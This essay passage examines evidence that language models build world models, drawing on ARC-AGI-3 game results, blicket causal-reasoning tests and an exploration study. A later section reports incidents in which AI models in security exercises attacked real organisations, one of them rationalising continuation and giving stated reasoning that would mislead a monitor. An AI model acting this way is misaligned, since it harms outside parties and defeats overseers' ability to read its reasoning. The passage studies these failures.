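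The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every developer's model alike. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people because it lets models remember their reasoning from one move to the next, as human players do. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Remembering a theory of the game evidently mattered more than how long the model thought about each move.

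Astra also wrote down its theories, using a shorthand it invented to record where things were, what the controls did and the order of moves to make. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards and moving patrols, including one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Part of Astra's model can be read directly in these notes and programs, whereas the theorems about agents and world models are about recovering an agent's model from its choices.

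The opening screen contains too little information for a context interpreter to get these results from it. The player has to discover the goal, learn what each action does, and use that knowledge to reach the goal. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, so it wasn't just trying everything. I think this is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can build a model of the consequences of actions in a setting it hasn't seen.

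The same process works with fewer resources. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system from an open model with 176 billion parameters. The system scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions, then record the confirmed and rejected rules in files. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, so anything the agents learned about those games was in the context and the files.

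Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic world models. He writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the key question is how robust this ability is. The games can't show how robust it is. ARC Prize points out that they are deterministic and have fixed goals, so pressing a button once reveals what it does in that situation. The player chooses when to press it, so there is no confounder either. By contrast, the clinic's drug cures some patients and not others, so a doctor who tries it once learns very little.

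### Choosing what to test

Jordan and colleagues call an action epistemic if the player learns something from it without getting closer to the goal, as when opening a cupboard to see what is inside. Experiments are epistemic actions, and choosing them well requires some idea of what each possible result would mean.

Psychologists study this in children with the "blicket" test. Some objects are blickets, and a machine lights up when the right objects are on it. The rule may be that any single blicket is enough, or that the machine needs two together. Suppose we try three objects one at a time and the machine stays dark. If one blicket is enough, none of the three is a blicket. If it takes two, we have learned nothing about which objects are blickets and should try pairs. An experimenter who never considers the two-blicket rule will stop too early and confidently report a false conclusion.

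GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a version of this test in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). The models were reliable when one blicket was enough but struggled when the machine needed a combination, even if the evidence for the combination was equally good. Adults have the same bias, and the models' conclusions were more like adults' than children's. The models did better when the researchers had them list possible rules and eliminate those that conflicted with the results.

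We would expect this bias from a system that starts with the most familiar kind of cause, since most switches work on their own. That is a sensible starting point, but the models fail to look for a test that could show the familiar rule is wrong. Their improvement suggests that they could use the evidence once the alternatives were explicit.

Familiarity can also help an experimenter. A researcher who has read thousands of papers knows which experiments tend to be informative, and a language model has read more papers than any person. This judgment can come largely from recognising the type of problem. Inventing a method is different because it requires predicting the result of doing something the literature doesn't describe. An agent also has to interpret its results correctly to benefit from an experiment.

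### Knowing the right action and taking it

A model may also work out the right action and then take another. Schmied and colleagues tested a Gemma model on a task where it chose among buttons with unknown payouts. Most of the time, it worked out the right choice but instead pressed the best button it had already tried. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning, rewarding good results. This made the model explore more and narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its actions.

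A model can also succeed while misunderstanding its situation. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that clicking teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level was easy enough for the actions to work anyway. The second level depended on pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on targets until it ran out of chances. The first level alone would have suggested that the model understood the game. The change in the second level exposed its mistake, much as changing the clinic's policy shows that someone has mistaken a correlation for an effect.

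### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which a misread situation led to real harm. Claude models had to break into a fictional target in security exercises and were told they had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, they did have access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

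An instruction like this is evidence, and a careful reasoner would give it weight but not unlimited weight. Suppose it makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet. Suppose also that the model then meets three independent signs of reality, each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds become

99 / 5³ = 99 / 125 ≈ 0.8

so the real internet is now slightly more likely. The model should have stopped well before that point, because the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If attacking a real organisation does 100 times as much harm as completing the exercise does good, the attack is wrong once the chance that the target is real exceeds 1 in 101.

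Anthropic examined three of the cases in depth, and the reasoning failed differently in each. In one, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and concluded, against most of the evidence, that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the run, it usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck.

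Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this, because it could reach the company and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its decision to attack came at least partly from a misreading that better information could correct.

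The case that worries Anthropic most is Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The earlier context had evidently affected how the model interpreted each new piece of evidence.

Anthropic at first accepted the model's stated belief that the setting wasn't real as the explanation for the attack. If that belief had been driving the attack, weakening it should have changed the model's behaviour, so the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In some of its reasoning, it noted that the next step would work whether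 or not the setting was real. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. The stated belief would also have misled a program designed to detect reckless behaviour from the model's reasoning, causing it to miss this incident.

Continuing the attack fits the text of a security exercise, so a context interpreter could have produced most of this behaviour. The models could track consequences in a narrow sense, because they carried out long series of actions that succeeded, but they did not account for the consequences for anyone outside the task.

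Newer models seem better, but not reliably. In an imitation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that the setting was simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real setting.

A milder version of the same weakness affects ordinary work. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles with "what did the user want me to do". This is one commentator's judgement, but it concerns the model that scored 100% on games without instructions. In those games, a new level appears when the player has found the right goal. An agent working for a user gets no such signal, so if it misjudges what the user wants, it may competently carry out the wrong plan.
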